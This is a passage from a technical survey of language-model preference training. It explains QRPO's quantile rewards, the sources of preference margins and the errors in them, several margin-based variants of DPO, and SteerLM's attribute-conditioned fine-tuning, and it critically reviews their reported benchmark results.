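With $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is $0.1 \times (e^{10} - 1)$, or about 2,203, and $\beta\log Z$ is about 0.77. A response with a quantile of 0.95 gets a target implicit reward of 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio of 1.80, so the policy should make this response $e^{1.80}$, or about 6.1, times as probable as the reference policy does.

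| Quantile | Target implicit reward | Target probability relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.67 | 0.0012 times |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.067 times |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | 1 times |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 6.1 times |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times |

QRPO treats a pair of good responses differently from a pair of poor ones. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt score between 3 and 8.5, and few score above 8. Responses rated 9 and 8 then both have high quantiles, so training raises the probability of both. Responses rated 2 and 1 have quantiles of 0, so training lowers the probability of both.

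A quantile is still relative, however. If the reference policy usually scores 9 on an easy prompt, a response rated 8 has a low quantile and loses probability. Quantiles also discard the size of the difference between two scores. Moving from 8 to 9 raises the quantile only by the share of reference responses that score between the two.

QRPO raises a response's probability only if the response ranks high enough among those the reference policy writes, and the cutoff depends on $\beta$. It is the top 23% at $\beta = 0.1$, the top 5% at 0.01 and the top 1% at 0.001. With a weak penalty (a small $\beta$), QRPO therefore lowers the probability of nearly every response it trains on and relies on the network to generalise towards better ones. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results this way, at $\beta = 0.0003$, but found that such models improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply.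 They consider the approach too risky for models that have to do many different tasks.

The formula for $Z$ also assumes that rewards are nearly continuous. Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, so their quantiles are not uniform. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give another version that estimates how often each value occurs and computes $Z$ from those frequencies.

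### QRPO's experiments

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and single-round REBEL on two models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. They used UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, a dataset of 98,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Llama model. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and most of the rankings for DPO and SimPO. Each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

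| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO came first or joint first in all four settings. Its lead over DPO ranged from 0 to 10.4 points, and its lead over SimPO, which uses only rankings, was at most 2.8 points. In both Mistral settings, QRPO's win rate without length control was lower than DPO's. Comparing REBEL with DPO is a more direct test of whether the size of a reward difference helps, because both work on pairs. REBEL did no better than DPO in three settings and was 0.1 points ahead in the fourth.

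The team also trained the Llama model to solve LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases a program passes. QRPO's average pass rate was 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, so QRPO's lead over DPO is only suggestive. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the information the baselines lose when they turn pass rates into preferences. That can't explain REBEL's result, since REBEL uses the difference in pass rates and still did worse than DPO.

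Some evidence suggests that graded scores reduce length bias. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, implicit reward rose with response length under DPO and SimPO but not under REBEL or QRPO. ArmoRM's training included a correction for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the scores preserve this correction but binary rankings lose it. On UltraFeedback, however, the QRPO Llama model's win rate was 65.6% without length control and 49.8% with it, which suggests that many of its answers were still long.

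### The cost of estimating quantiles

QRPO estimates the quantile $q$ of each training response. Before training, the reference policy generates $n$ responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The estimate is the share of these scores that are no higher than the training response's score. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which for a median response is 0.5 with one reference response and 0.11 with 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.11 changes the target probability by a factor of about three. This noise is considerable, but far smaller than the noise in a direct estimate of $Z(x)$.

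The chat experiments used only one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one, the estimated quantile is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the training response scored at least as high as a single response from the reference policy. Over many prompts these estimates average out to the true quantile, so a network can recover some of the gradation by pooling similar cases. But QRPO's Magpie-Air results are weak evidence for the value of finely graded scores, because each training example carried only one bit of information. The estimate has four possible values with three reference responses, and 21 with the 20 used for LeetCode.

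More reference responses helped when the training responses also came from the reference policy, because those are spread over the whole range of quantiles. They made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model, because most of those score higher than nearly everything the reference policy writes. Similarly, once the policy has improved a great deal, its responses all have quantiles near 1, and the developer has to adopt a new reference policy and sample again. The developer generates the extra reference responses once, before training, and can also use them as training data.

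### When pairs help

A pointwise method needs only one response, but that doesn't make it more accurate. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare reward models trained by regression on individual scores with those trained by regression on the differences between scores for the same prompt. They model the true reward as the sum of a part that the network can learn and an arbitrary amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. For example, if a judge scores every answer to one question two points too high, $b(x)$ is 2 for that question.

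Suppose there are $N_x$ prompts, with $N$ scored responses in total, and the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate functions. Leaving out constants and a factor for the size of that set, the bounds on the squared error are

$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + F R}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + F R}{N}$$

Here $F$ is the largest value any candidate can take, $R$ is the largest possible score, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best candidate. It is above zero when no candidate can represent $b(x)$, and more data doesn't reduce it. Taking differences removes both $b(x)$ and $\varepsilon$. Using pairs also shrinks the $FR$ term, by a factor of four with four responses per prompt. A bound is only a worst-case guarantee, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which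 pointwise regression fails and pairwise regression succeeds.

Pairs no longer have this clear advantage when the learner fits a linear function of known features. Taking differences still removes the bias from $b(x)$, but it can increase the variance. If two responses to a prompt have almost the same features, the difference between their scores is mostly noise, whereas each score on its own still helps to estimate the function. Pointwise regression can therefore be better when $b(x)$ is small and responses to the same prompt are similar. Lee and colleagues found this trade-off in toy experiments and in tests with language models.

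Their theory covers reward models, not policies, but $\beta\log Z(x)$ also depends only on the prompt, and RPO removes it by taking differences. QRPO's quantiles are similarly unaffected by shifts that depend only on the prompt. If a judge scores every answer to a prompt two points too high, the reference policy's answers also score two points higher, so no quantile changes. QRPO's loss uses one response at a time, but its score still compares that response with other answers to the same prompt.

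## How margins are obtained and where they go wrong

MMPO, ODPO and RPO all use an estimated margin but treat it as exact, so any error in it affects what the policy learns. The likely errors depend on where the margin came from.

### What each source measures

Human strength labels record a direct comparison of two responses, and the developer assigns each label a number. This assumes that annotators mean the same thing by a label such as "much better" and that the numbers are spaced correctly.

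Subtracting one rating from another assumes that the judge, human or AI, applied the same standard in two separate judgements. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators who agree on which response is better can still give inconsistent scores.

A margin computed as the difference between two rewards is a reward model's prediction. If the model was trained on binary comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference estimates the log-odds that an annotator would prefer the first response, so it can be large even when the difference in quality is trivial. Using it as a margin also relies on the reward model being accurate on these responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe earlier work that averages the difference over several reward models, which reduces errors specific to one model but not errors that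 all of them share.

If a dataset has no scores, a developer could set margins by text similarity, giving a small margin to pairs of nearly identical responses. This assumes that the more two responses differ in wording, the more they differ in quality. But changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong, and two equally good poems may share almost no words.

Annotators can also compare two preferences and say which is stronger. Their answers rank the margins without assigning them numbers. This method assumes that people can compare differences in quality even when the two pairs of responses are to unrelated prompts.

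### Equal steps on an ordinal scale

Strength labels form an ordinal scale, which fixes the order of the categories but not the distances between them. Developers usually number three levels 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 4 would express the same order. The table shows MMPO's targets under both numberings, with $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Label | First number | Target | Second number | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
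| Slightly better | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.622 |
| Better | 2 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.731 |
| Much better | 3 | 0.818 | 4 | 0.881 |

The labels have the same ranking and every pair has the same winner in both cases, so DPO would train identically. But MMPO's stopping point for a "much better" pair moves from Δ = 1.5 to Δ = 2. Retuning $\gamma$ can't undo this, because $\gamma$ multiplies every margin by the same factor. Offsets and weights also change, but a filter keeps the same pairs as long as its threshold stays at the same label.

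When responses are rated individually, renumbering the rating scale can change which margin is larger. For example, three responses rated 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced, but if the top rating is renumbered as 4, the margin between the top two responses becomes twice the margin between the bottom two.

Some evidence suggests that strength labels are informative. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, studied pairs in HelpSteer3 that several people had judged. They set aside one person's judgement, kept the pair if all the others preferred the same response, and checked whether the set-aside judgement matched. Agreement was 96.35% when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and 100% when it was higher. Stronger labels are therefore more reproducible. But agreement is already 100% for middling strengths, so the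 test can't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

One alternative is to estimate the spacing between labels from the data. In an ordinal model, an annotator perceives the true lead plus some noise and picks the label whose interval contains the result. If the boundaries are at 0, 1 and 3, the true lead is 2, and the noise is logistic, the annotator chooses "better" 46% of the time, "much better" 27% and "slightly better" 15%, and prefers the other response 12% of the time. Training can fit the boundaries, so there is no need to assume equal steps. Khorasani and colleagues describe this kind of model but do not train policies with it, and their own losses use 1, 2 and 3.

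### Noise, scale and length

Noise in ratings tends to exaggerate small margins. Suppose a judge's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ratings of two equally good responses will then differ by 1.13 points on average, and the margin will always be positive because the dataset labels the higher-rated response as preferred. At $\gamma = 1.1$, the value that Kim and colleagues used for their larger models on UltraFeedback, a margin of 1.13 gives a target of 0.78 when the correct target is 0.5. This soft target is still biased, though less than DPO's label of 1.

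The same margin can also mean different things on different prompts. Subtracting one rating from another removes a judge's tendency to score every answer to a prompt too high, but not a tendency to spread scores too widely or narrowly. If a judge scores essays only from 6 to 9 but uses the full ten-point scale for arithmetic, a margin of 3 is the largest possible for essays but moderate for arithmetic.

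People's judgements may also be noisier on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues represent this by dividing the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a scale $q(x)$ that depends on the prompt:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

With a reward difference of 2, the preference probability is 0.88 when $q = 1$ and 0.73 when $q = 2$. Binary labels determine only the ratio of the reward difference to $q$, so the same labels are consistent with a small difference judged precisely or a large one judged noisily.

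A judge's preference for length affects margins even when it doesn't change the winner. Suppose two responses deserve 8 and 5, and the judge adds a point to the longer one. The margin is then 4 if the better response is longer and 2 if the worse one is. DPO gets the same label in both cases, but a method that uses the margin learns part of the judge's preference for length.

Length also affects Δ directly. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response can produce the same Δ with a smaller change per token.

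### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues designed their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), to avoid rating scales. An annotator sees two pairs, each with a known winner, and says which preference is stronger. The loss for the stronger pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta_s - \mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(\bar\Delta_w)\big]\big)$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the policy's gap on the stronger pair, and $\bar\Delta_w$ is the gap of a slowly updated copy of the policy on the weaker pair. The clip keeps the offset between 0 and 10 to stabilise training. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the offset as a constant, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

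If an annotator judges that the preference in pair B is stronger than in pair A, and the model copy's gap on pair A is 2, then pair B gets an offset of 2. The annotator decides only which pair should have the larger margin, and the model's gap sets the size of the offset. All gaps are 0 at the start of training, so the loss is initially the same as DPO's.

Sampling matters too, because only the stronger pair in each comparison gets a gradient. If the developer matches pairs at random, the strongest pairs nearly always get a gradient and the weakest almost never do, so random matching also gives stronger pairs more weight. An alternative called iterative sampling makes every pair the stronger one equally often.

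The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback. Chittepu and colleagues derived the strength comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings in one experiment, and in another they used GPT-4.1-mini to make the comparisons for a random sample of 5,000 preferences. The table gives win rates against plain DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM.

| Method | Full dataset, comparisons from ratings | 5,000 preferences, comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini |
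|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Rating margin as offset | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Rating margin as weight | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 57.8% | not tested |

ODPO's experiments left open whether grading the offset is better than giving every pair the same one. The first two rows provide some evidence that it is, since the graded offset did better in both experiments. However, more than half of UltraFeedback's margins exceed 1, so a larger constant offset might have closed some of the gap.

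DPO-PoP's lead over the rating offset is only 1.1 points on the full dataset, which is within the reported uncertainty. The lead is 5.3 points with GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons, but part of that may come from extra training, because DPO-PoP used up to two comparisons per preference. In a test on 7,500 preferences, DPO-PoP's win rate was 57% with one comparison per preference, 71% with two and 77% with four, compared with 60% for the rating offset. Chittepu and colleagues highlight the 17-point lead with four comparisons, but DPO-PoP then had four times as many training examples. They gave the baselines a second pass over the full dataset, after which none exceeded 59.5%, but they report no such check for the smaller datasets.

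The noise tests also give reason to doubt how much the strength comparisons contribute. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped comparisons at random, the win rate under random sampling fell. They then flipped comparisons more often when the two margins were close, at several noise levels. If those margins are differences between ten-point ratings, even a comparison with the largest possible gap between margins keeps its correct label only 64% of the time at the highest noise level. The win rate still rose slightly, from 56% to 59%. They suggest that the noise acts as regularisation. Another possibility is that much of the benefit comes from an offset that grows during training, regardless of which pair the annotator considers stronger.

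Iterative sampling raised accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback preferences to 80%, compared with 71% for plain DPO, but its responses won less often than those from random sampling. Most of the accuracy gain was on weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell somewhat.

### Dynamic margins from the model's own gap

Other methods compute the margin only from the gap between the policy's own rewards for the two responses. Such a margin adds no new information about quality, because the gap depends only on the model and the labels it has already trained on. Two pairs with the same gap get the same margin, even if the ratings differ by 1 in one pair and by 7 in the other. A self-computed margin can still make training more robust. When a pair's label contradicts the labels on many similar pairs, its gap will probably be small or negative, and giving the pair less weight limits the damage.

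γ-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, works this way. Let $g_i$ be the policy's gap on pair $i$. Before each update, the method chooses margins $\gamma_i$ for the pairs by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma(g_i - \gamma_i) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{uniform}), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

Lowering a margin reduces the first term, most of all where $g_i$ is small. If the average margin is fixed, minimisation therefore moves margin from pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones. The KL term limits how uneven the margins become. The policy then trains on $-\log\sigma(g_i - \gamma_i)$ with the margins held constant.

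The paper describes pairs with small gaps as ambiguous. A small gap may also mean that the model hasn't yet learned a difference that people find obvious, in which case γ-PO would weaken the training signal where it is most needed. The paper derives an approximate link to label smoothing, with more smoothing for smaller gaps. But the approximation assumes that the change in margin is much smaller than the gap, and this is least likely to hold for the ambiguous pairs.

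Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. For a Mistral model, the Arena-Hard score rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. A reward model scored five responses per prompt to create the preference pairs, so score differences were available. None of the baselines used them, so the experiments don't show whether a self-computed margin is as good as one based on the reward model's scores.

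Khorasani and colleagues also tested γ-PO, in its DPO form, with a baseline margin of 0.02 and a regularisation coefficient of 10. At those settings, no margin can differ from the baseline by more than about 0.00004, so the loss is almost exactly DPO's. Yet their 1-billion-parameter model trained with γ-PO won 54.6% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, with a 95% interval of 51.3% to 57.9%. The interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. A lead of four or five points from a single run may therefore be very weak evidence that one method is better.

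### Ratio margins

The right size for a constant margin depends heavily on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Pythia model with SimPO on pairs with small reward gaps. The model's win rate was 3.2% with a margin of 6 and 49.5% with a margin of 1. On pairs with large gaps, the same change in margin changed the win rate by only about one point.

Their method, ξ-DPO, measures separation as a ratio. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. The ratio and the loss are

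$$R = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad L = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - R)^2$$

Both averages are negative, so $R$ always lies between −1 and 1. SimPO's $\beta$ would multiply the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels. If $a_w = -0.8$ and $a_l = -1.2$, then $R = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. With $\xi = 0.3$, the loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and training raises $R$ towards 0.3. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so the loss only weakly pulls back a pair whose $R$ has passed $\xi$.

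Developers set $\xi$ from the distribution of gaps before training. Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for datasets with small gaps, which they associate with a strong reward model, and the 97th to 99.9th for datasets with large gaps. They report better benchmark results than existing methods, and that results vary little with $\xi$ within the recommended range.

The ratio makes the setting easier to choose, but every pair still has the same target, so pairs A and B are still treated alike. A given ratio also does not correspond to a fixed difference in quality. Average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.15 also give $R = 0.2$, though their difference is only an eighth as large as in the first example. Predictable text, such as code, can therefore reach a given ratio with a much smaller change in log-probability.

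### Uncertainty-normalised margins

Khorasani and colleagues keep the human strength label as the margin and add a learned scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. They tested two forms of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)} - \tau m\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - \tau m}{q(x)}\right)$$

The first, called advantage-only, raises the lead that the preferred response needs on prompts with a large $q$. With $\tau m = 1$ and $q = 2$, the preferred response needs a Δ of 2 to match the offset. In the second, called whole-residual, the preferred response needs a Δ of 1 for the same $\tau m$, whatever the value of $q$, and a larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to shortfalls.

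The team estimates $q$ before training the final policy. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then computes Δ for the pairs in the group left out of its training. The team trains a small network to predict $q$ from an embedding of the prompt, minimising the whole-residual loss with the pilots' Δ values held fixed. The network assigns a larger $q$ where Δ tends to fall short of the margin and a smaller one where it tends to exceed it. The $q$ values stay between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.

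Another version divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, both when fitting $q$ and when training the policy. The table shows win rates against DPO for Llama 3.1 8B on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, using a Skywork reward model as the judge. All four versions use the strength labels.

| Length-normalised | Scale $q$ | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed at 1 | 54.8% |
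| No | Learned | 55.8% |
| Yes | Fixed at 1 | 56.6% |
| Yes | Learned | 65.3% |

Length normalisation and the learned scale each had little effect alone but a large effect together. One reason may be that the second row reused a scale fitted with a 1-billion-parameter model. In a direct comparison of the two length-normalised versions, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, against 17.8% for the fixed scale and 16.4% for DPO. Its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's on the HelpSteer3 prompts, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the result. But each policy comes from one training run, and the 8B pilots took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy.

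The learned scale probably doesn't measure annotator noise. Since $q$ reflects how far the pilots fall short of the margin, it may capture difficult prompts or poor pilots as easily as inconsistent annotators. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, even when the margins are known, $q$ can be identified for a single prompt only if the prompt has several comparisons that meet a certain condition. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 meet this requirement, leaving aside one record that compares a response with itself. Khorasani and colleagues also trained a network to predict the spread of annotators' judgements directly. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. A policy using them still beat DPO 56% to 44% on 400 prompts, so a scale can apparently help even if it doesn't measure what it is meant to.

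### How selecting pairs changes the implied reward

Even with perfect labels, how a developer selects pairs affects the reward differences that training implies. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and the best becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is either the worst or one chosen at random from the others.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on such data. They obtain exact formulas when the rejected response comes from a separate sample. Let $F$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given one. If no single response is very probable, the formulas reduce to

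$$r = (N-1)\log F + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F} + c$$

The first applies when the rejected response is random, and the second when it is the worst of $N$. Both preserve the true ranking but don't depend on how much better one response is than another.

| Responses compared | $N$ | Implied gap, random rejected response | Implied gap, worst rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
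| 90th percentile and median | 2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 90th percentile and median | 5 | 2.35 | 8.79 |
| 99th and 90th percentile | 2 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 99th and 90th percentile | 5 | 0.38 | 9.59 |

When the rejected responses are chosen at random, the implied gap between the median and the 90th percentile is about six times the gap between the 90th and 99th. When the worst responses are used instead, the first gap is slightly smaller than the second. So if a reward model trained on such data supplies the margins for ODPO or RPO, those margins partly reflect how the dataset was built.

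Both responses usually come from the same sample of $N$. The preferred response then always beats the rejected one, so the loss has no finite minimum unless the rewards are bounded. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with bounded rewards, the learned gaps approach those learned from separate samples as $N$ grows.

The implied gap between two responses also depends on what else the model tends to write, and is wider when many of its other responses rank between them. Developers can widen a gap deliberately by sampling more responses that fall between the ones they most need to distinguish. Increasing $N$ also widens the gaps, but it leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main constraint.

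## Conditioning on attribute scores: SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, trains a language model to write responses that match a list of scores. During training, the model sees each response's scores along with the prompt. Afterwards, a developer or user supplies the scores they want. The method is a form of supervised fine-tuning with no rejected response or reference policy, and it needs no margins because it never compares two responses.

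SteerLM keeps poor responses in the training data as examples of low scores, such as the response rated 2 in pair B. The response rated 8 in pair A becomes an example of an 8, so training doesn't penalise it for losing narrowly to a 9. SteerLM also uses absolute quality. Given a pair rated 2 and 1, DPO trains the model to favour the response rated 2, while SteerLM trains it on both responses as examples of what to write when someone requests a very low score.

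### The four steps

The process starts with an attribute predictor, which has the same role as a reward model but returns several scores. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations in which people had rated each response. They kept seven of the 13 attributes (quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness) and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The predictor is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes the scores as text.

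In the second step, the predictor labels the training data. SteerLM can therefore use datasets without attribute ratings, such as the 349,000 conversations of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogue. The predictor also replaces the human ratings in Open Assistant, since some annotators are stricter than others and a single predictor applies one standard throughout. However, any bias the predictor has learned affects every label.

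The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. A new copy of the base model learns to write the response $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the attribute string $v$, with the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the response's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the usual SFT loss with $v$ added to the input. For example, the prompt might be "How can I increase my productivity while working from home?", and the dataset might contain a funny but only moderately helpful answer. Its attribute string could be:

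`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

The string of attribute scores comes after the prompt and directly before the response. The loss covers only the response, so the model learns to follow the scores but isn't trained to write them.

The last step, bootstrapping, trains the model on its own output. Dong and colleagues collected every combination of scores in the data that had a quality of 9, drew from these at random, and had the model write several responses to each training prompt. They then scored these responses with the predictor and trained the model on them, using the predicted scores in place of the requested ones.

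To get good answers from the finished model, the team put a fixed string in front of every response, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0:

`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The best attribute string depends on the training data. With the HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues set complexity and verbosity to their maximum of 4. With HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, they got better results by setting both to 2.

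### What a request for high scores does

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of responses that have the given scores. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is

$$P(y \mid v, x) \propto P(v \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is how often the response occurs in the data for that prompt, and $P(v \mid x, y)$ is the probability that it would receive the scores $v$. If one response in ten earns a 9, requesting a 9 means sampling from that tenth. The optimal RLHF policy also reweights a starting distribution, but it uses $\exp(r/\beta)$. A developer can therefore lower $\beta$ to favour high rewards more strongly, whereas SteerLM has no such coefficient.

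Most prompts in a real dataset have only a few responses, and often none of them has the requested scores. The network must then generalise from other prompts, and the requested combination of scores may be unattainable.

### The 2023 experiments

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest competitors were ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco 65B, an open model from 2023. Dong and colleagues applied SteerLM to a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and to Llama 2 13B, and tested both on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 single-turn prompts. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers from 1 to 10, and each pair was shown in both orders to cancel any position bias. Twelve volunteers also ranked the answers of three models without knowing which model wrote which. The table includes Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated model.

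| Model | Total score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Elo, human judges | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | 104.2% | 1139 | 1040 | 1,906 |
| SteerLM 13B | 102.6% | 1110 | not tested | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | 102.4% | 1065 | 977 | 1,648 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100% | 1023 | 981 | 1,193 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.2% | 1001 | not tested | 1,417 |
| LLaMA 30B RLHF | 94.2% | 925 | not tested | 1,219 |

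GPT-4 and human judges both ranked SteerLM 43B first, but its answers were also the longest, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Dong and colleagues argue that this bias was slight, because SteerLM led its nearest rival by 74 points with GPT-4 and 59 with people. But the nearest rival was a different model in each case. SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT 3.5 was 116 points with GPT-4 and 59 with people. The human ratings have 95% intervals of nearly 90 points on either side, so the three models' intervals overlap.

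These models have different base models and training data, so the table can't show what SteerLM's method contributed. An ablation on the 43B model is more useful because each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Total score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant without scores | 79.7% |
| Human scores added to the input | 96.2% |
| Further training on 3,400 top-rated responses | 98.1% |
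| Predicted scores instead of human ones | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Bootstrapping | 104.2% |

Adding scores produced the largest gain, at 16.5 points. But the model without scores was a weak baseline because it had learned to imitate every response in Open Assistant, good or bad. A stronger baseline would be an ordinary SFT model trained only on the best responses. Guanaco was trained this way on Open Assistant and reached 102.4%, though from a larger base model. Replacing human scores with predicted ones added 4.6 points, which suggests that noise in individual human ratings hurts performance.

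### The HelpSteer follow-up

In November 2023, Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 70B, using the new HelpSteer ratings. Their predictor was a regression model that output scores directly as numbers, which worked better than generating them as text. They dropped bootstrapping because it had helped little. They trained the policy on Open Assistant conversations, which the predictor had labelled with HelpSteer's five attributes and four of Open Assistant's own.

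| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Open Assistant | 6.29 | 0.493 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 |
| SteerLM, Open Assistant attributes only | 6.90 | 0.539 |
| SteerLM, HelpSteer attributes only | 7.36 | 0.556 |
| SteerLM, all nine attributes | 7.54 | 0.561 |

TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to true answers rather than common misconceptions. SteerLM scored highest on both benchmarks. People preferred its answers to Llama 2 Chat's 57.5% of the time and to the RLHF model's 62.9% of the time. The RLHF model also took about five times as much computing power to train.

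However, none of the baselines used the HelpSteer ratings. With only the Open Assistant attributes, SteerLM scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, slightly below DPO on the same dataset. Its lead therefore seems to come mostly from the extra ratings rather than from conditioning. HelpSteer's four rated responses per prompt would have been enough to build DPO pairs, but the comparison doesn't include a DPO model trained on them. Like the first SteerLM results, these are now dated. All the models build on Llama 2, and later open models score well above 7.54 on MT-Bench, though with a newer judge.

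Removing any one HelpSteer attribute lowered the MT-Bench score, and removing correctness lowered it most, to 6.92. Wang and colleagues infer that the model uses each attribute to control the corresponding quality of its answers. This holds for verbosity, since removing it shortened the answers. It is less clear for correctness, since removing correctness lowered TruthfulQA less (to 0.547) than removing verbosity did (to 0.522).

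### Nothing enforces the requested scores

SteerLM's loss raises the probability of a dataset response given its scores. It doesn't penalise the model for writing a response that misses the requested scores, and bootstrapping doesn't add such a penalty. If the model receives a request for quality 9 and writes a response that the predictor rates 6, the response becomes a training example for quality 6.

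Tests of control gave mixed results. In the HelpSteer study, raising the verbosity setting increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity moved the reading level by only 0.6 of a school grade. Dong and colleagues tested toxicity control on 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the toxicity measured by a separate classifier only from 0.063 to 0.104. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. The humour setting could change an answer's content as well as its tone. When a user asked for a joke, the model told one with humour at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

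### SteerLM 2.0

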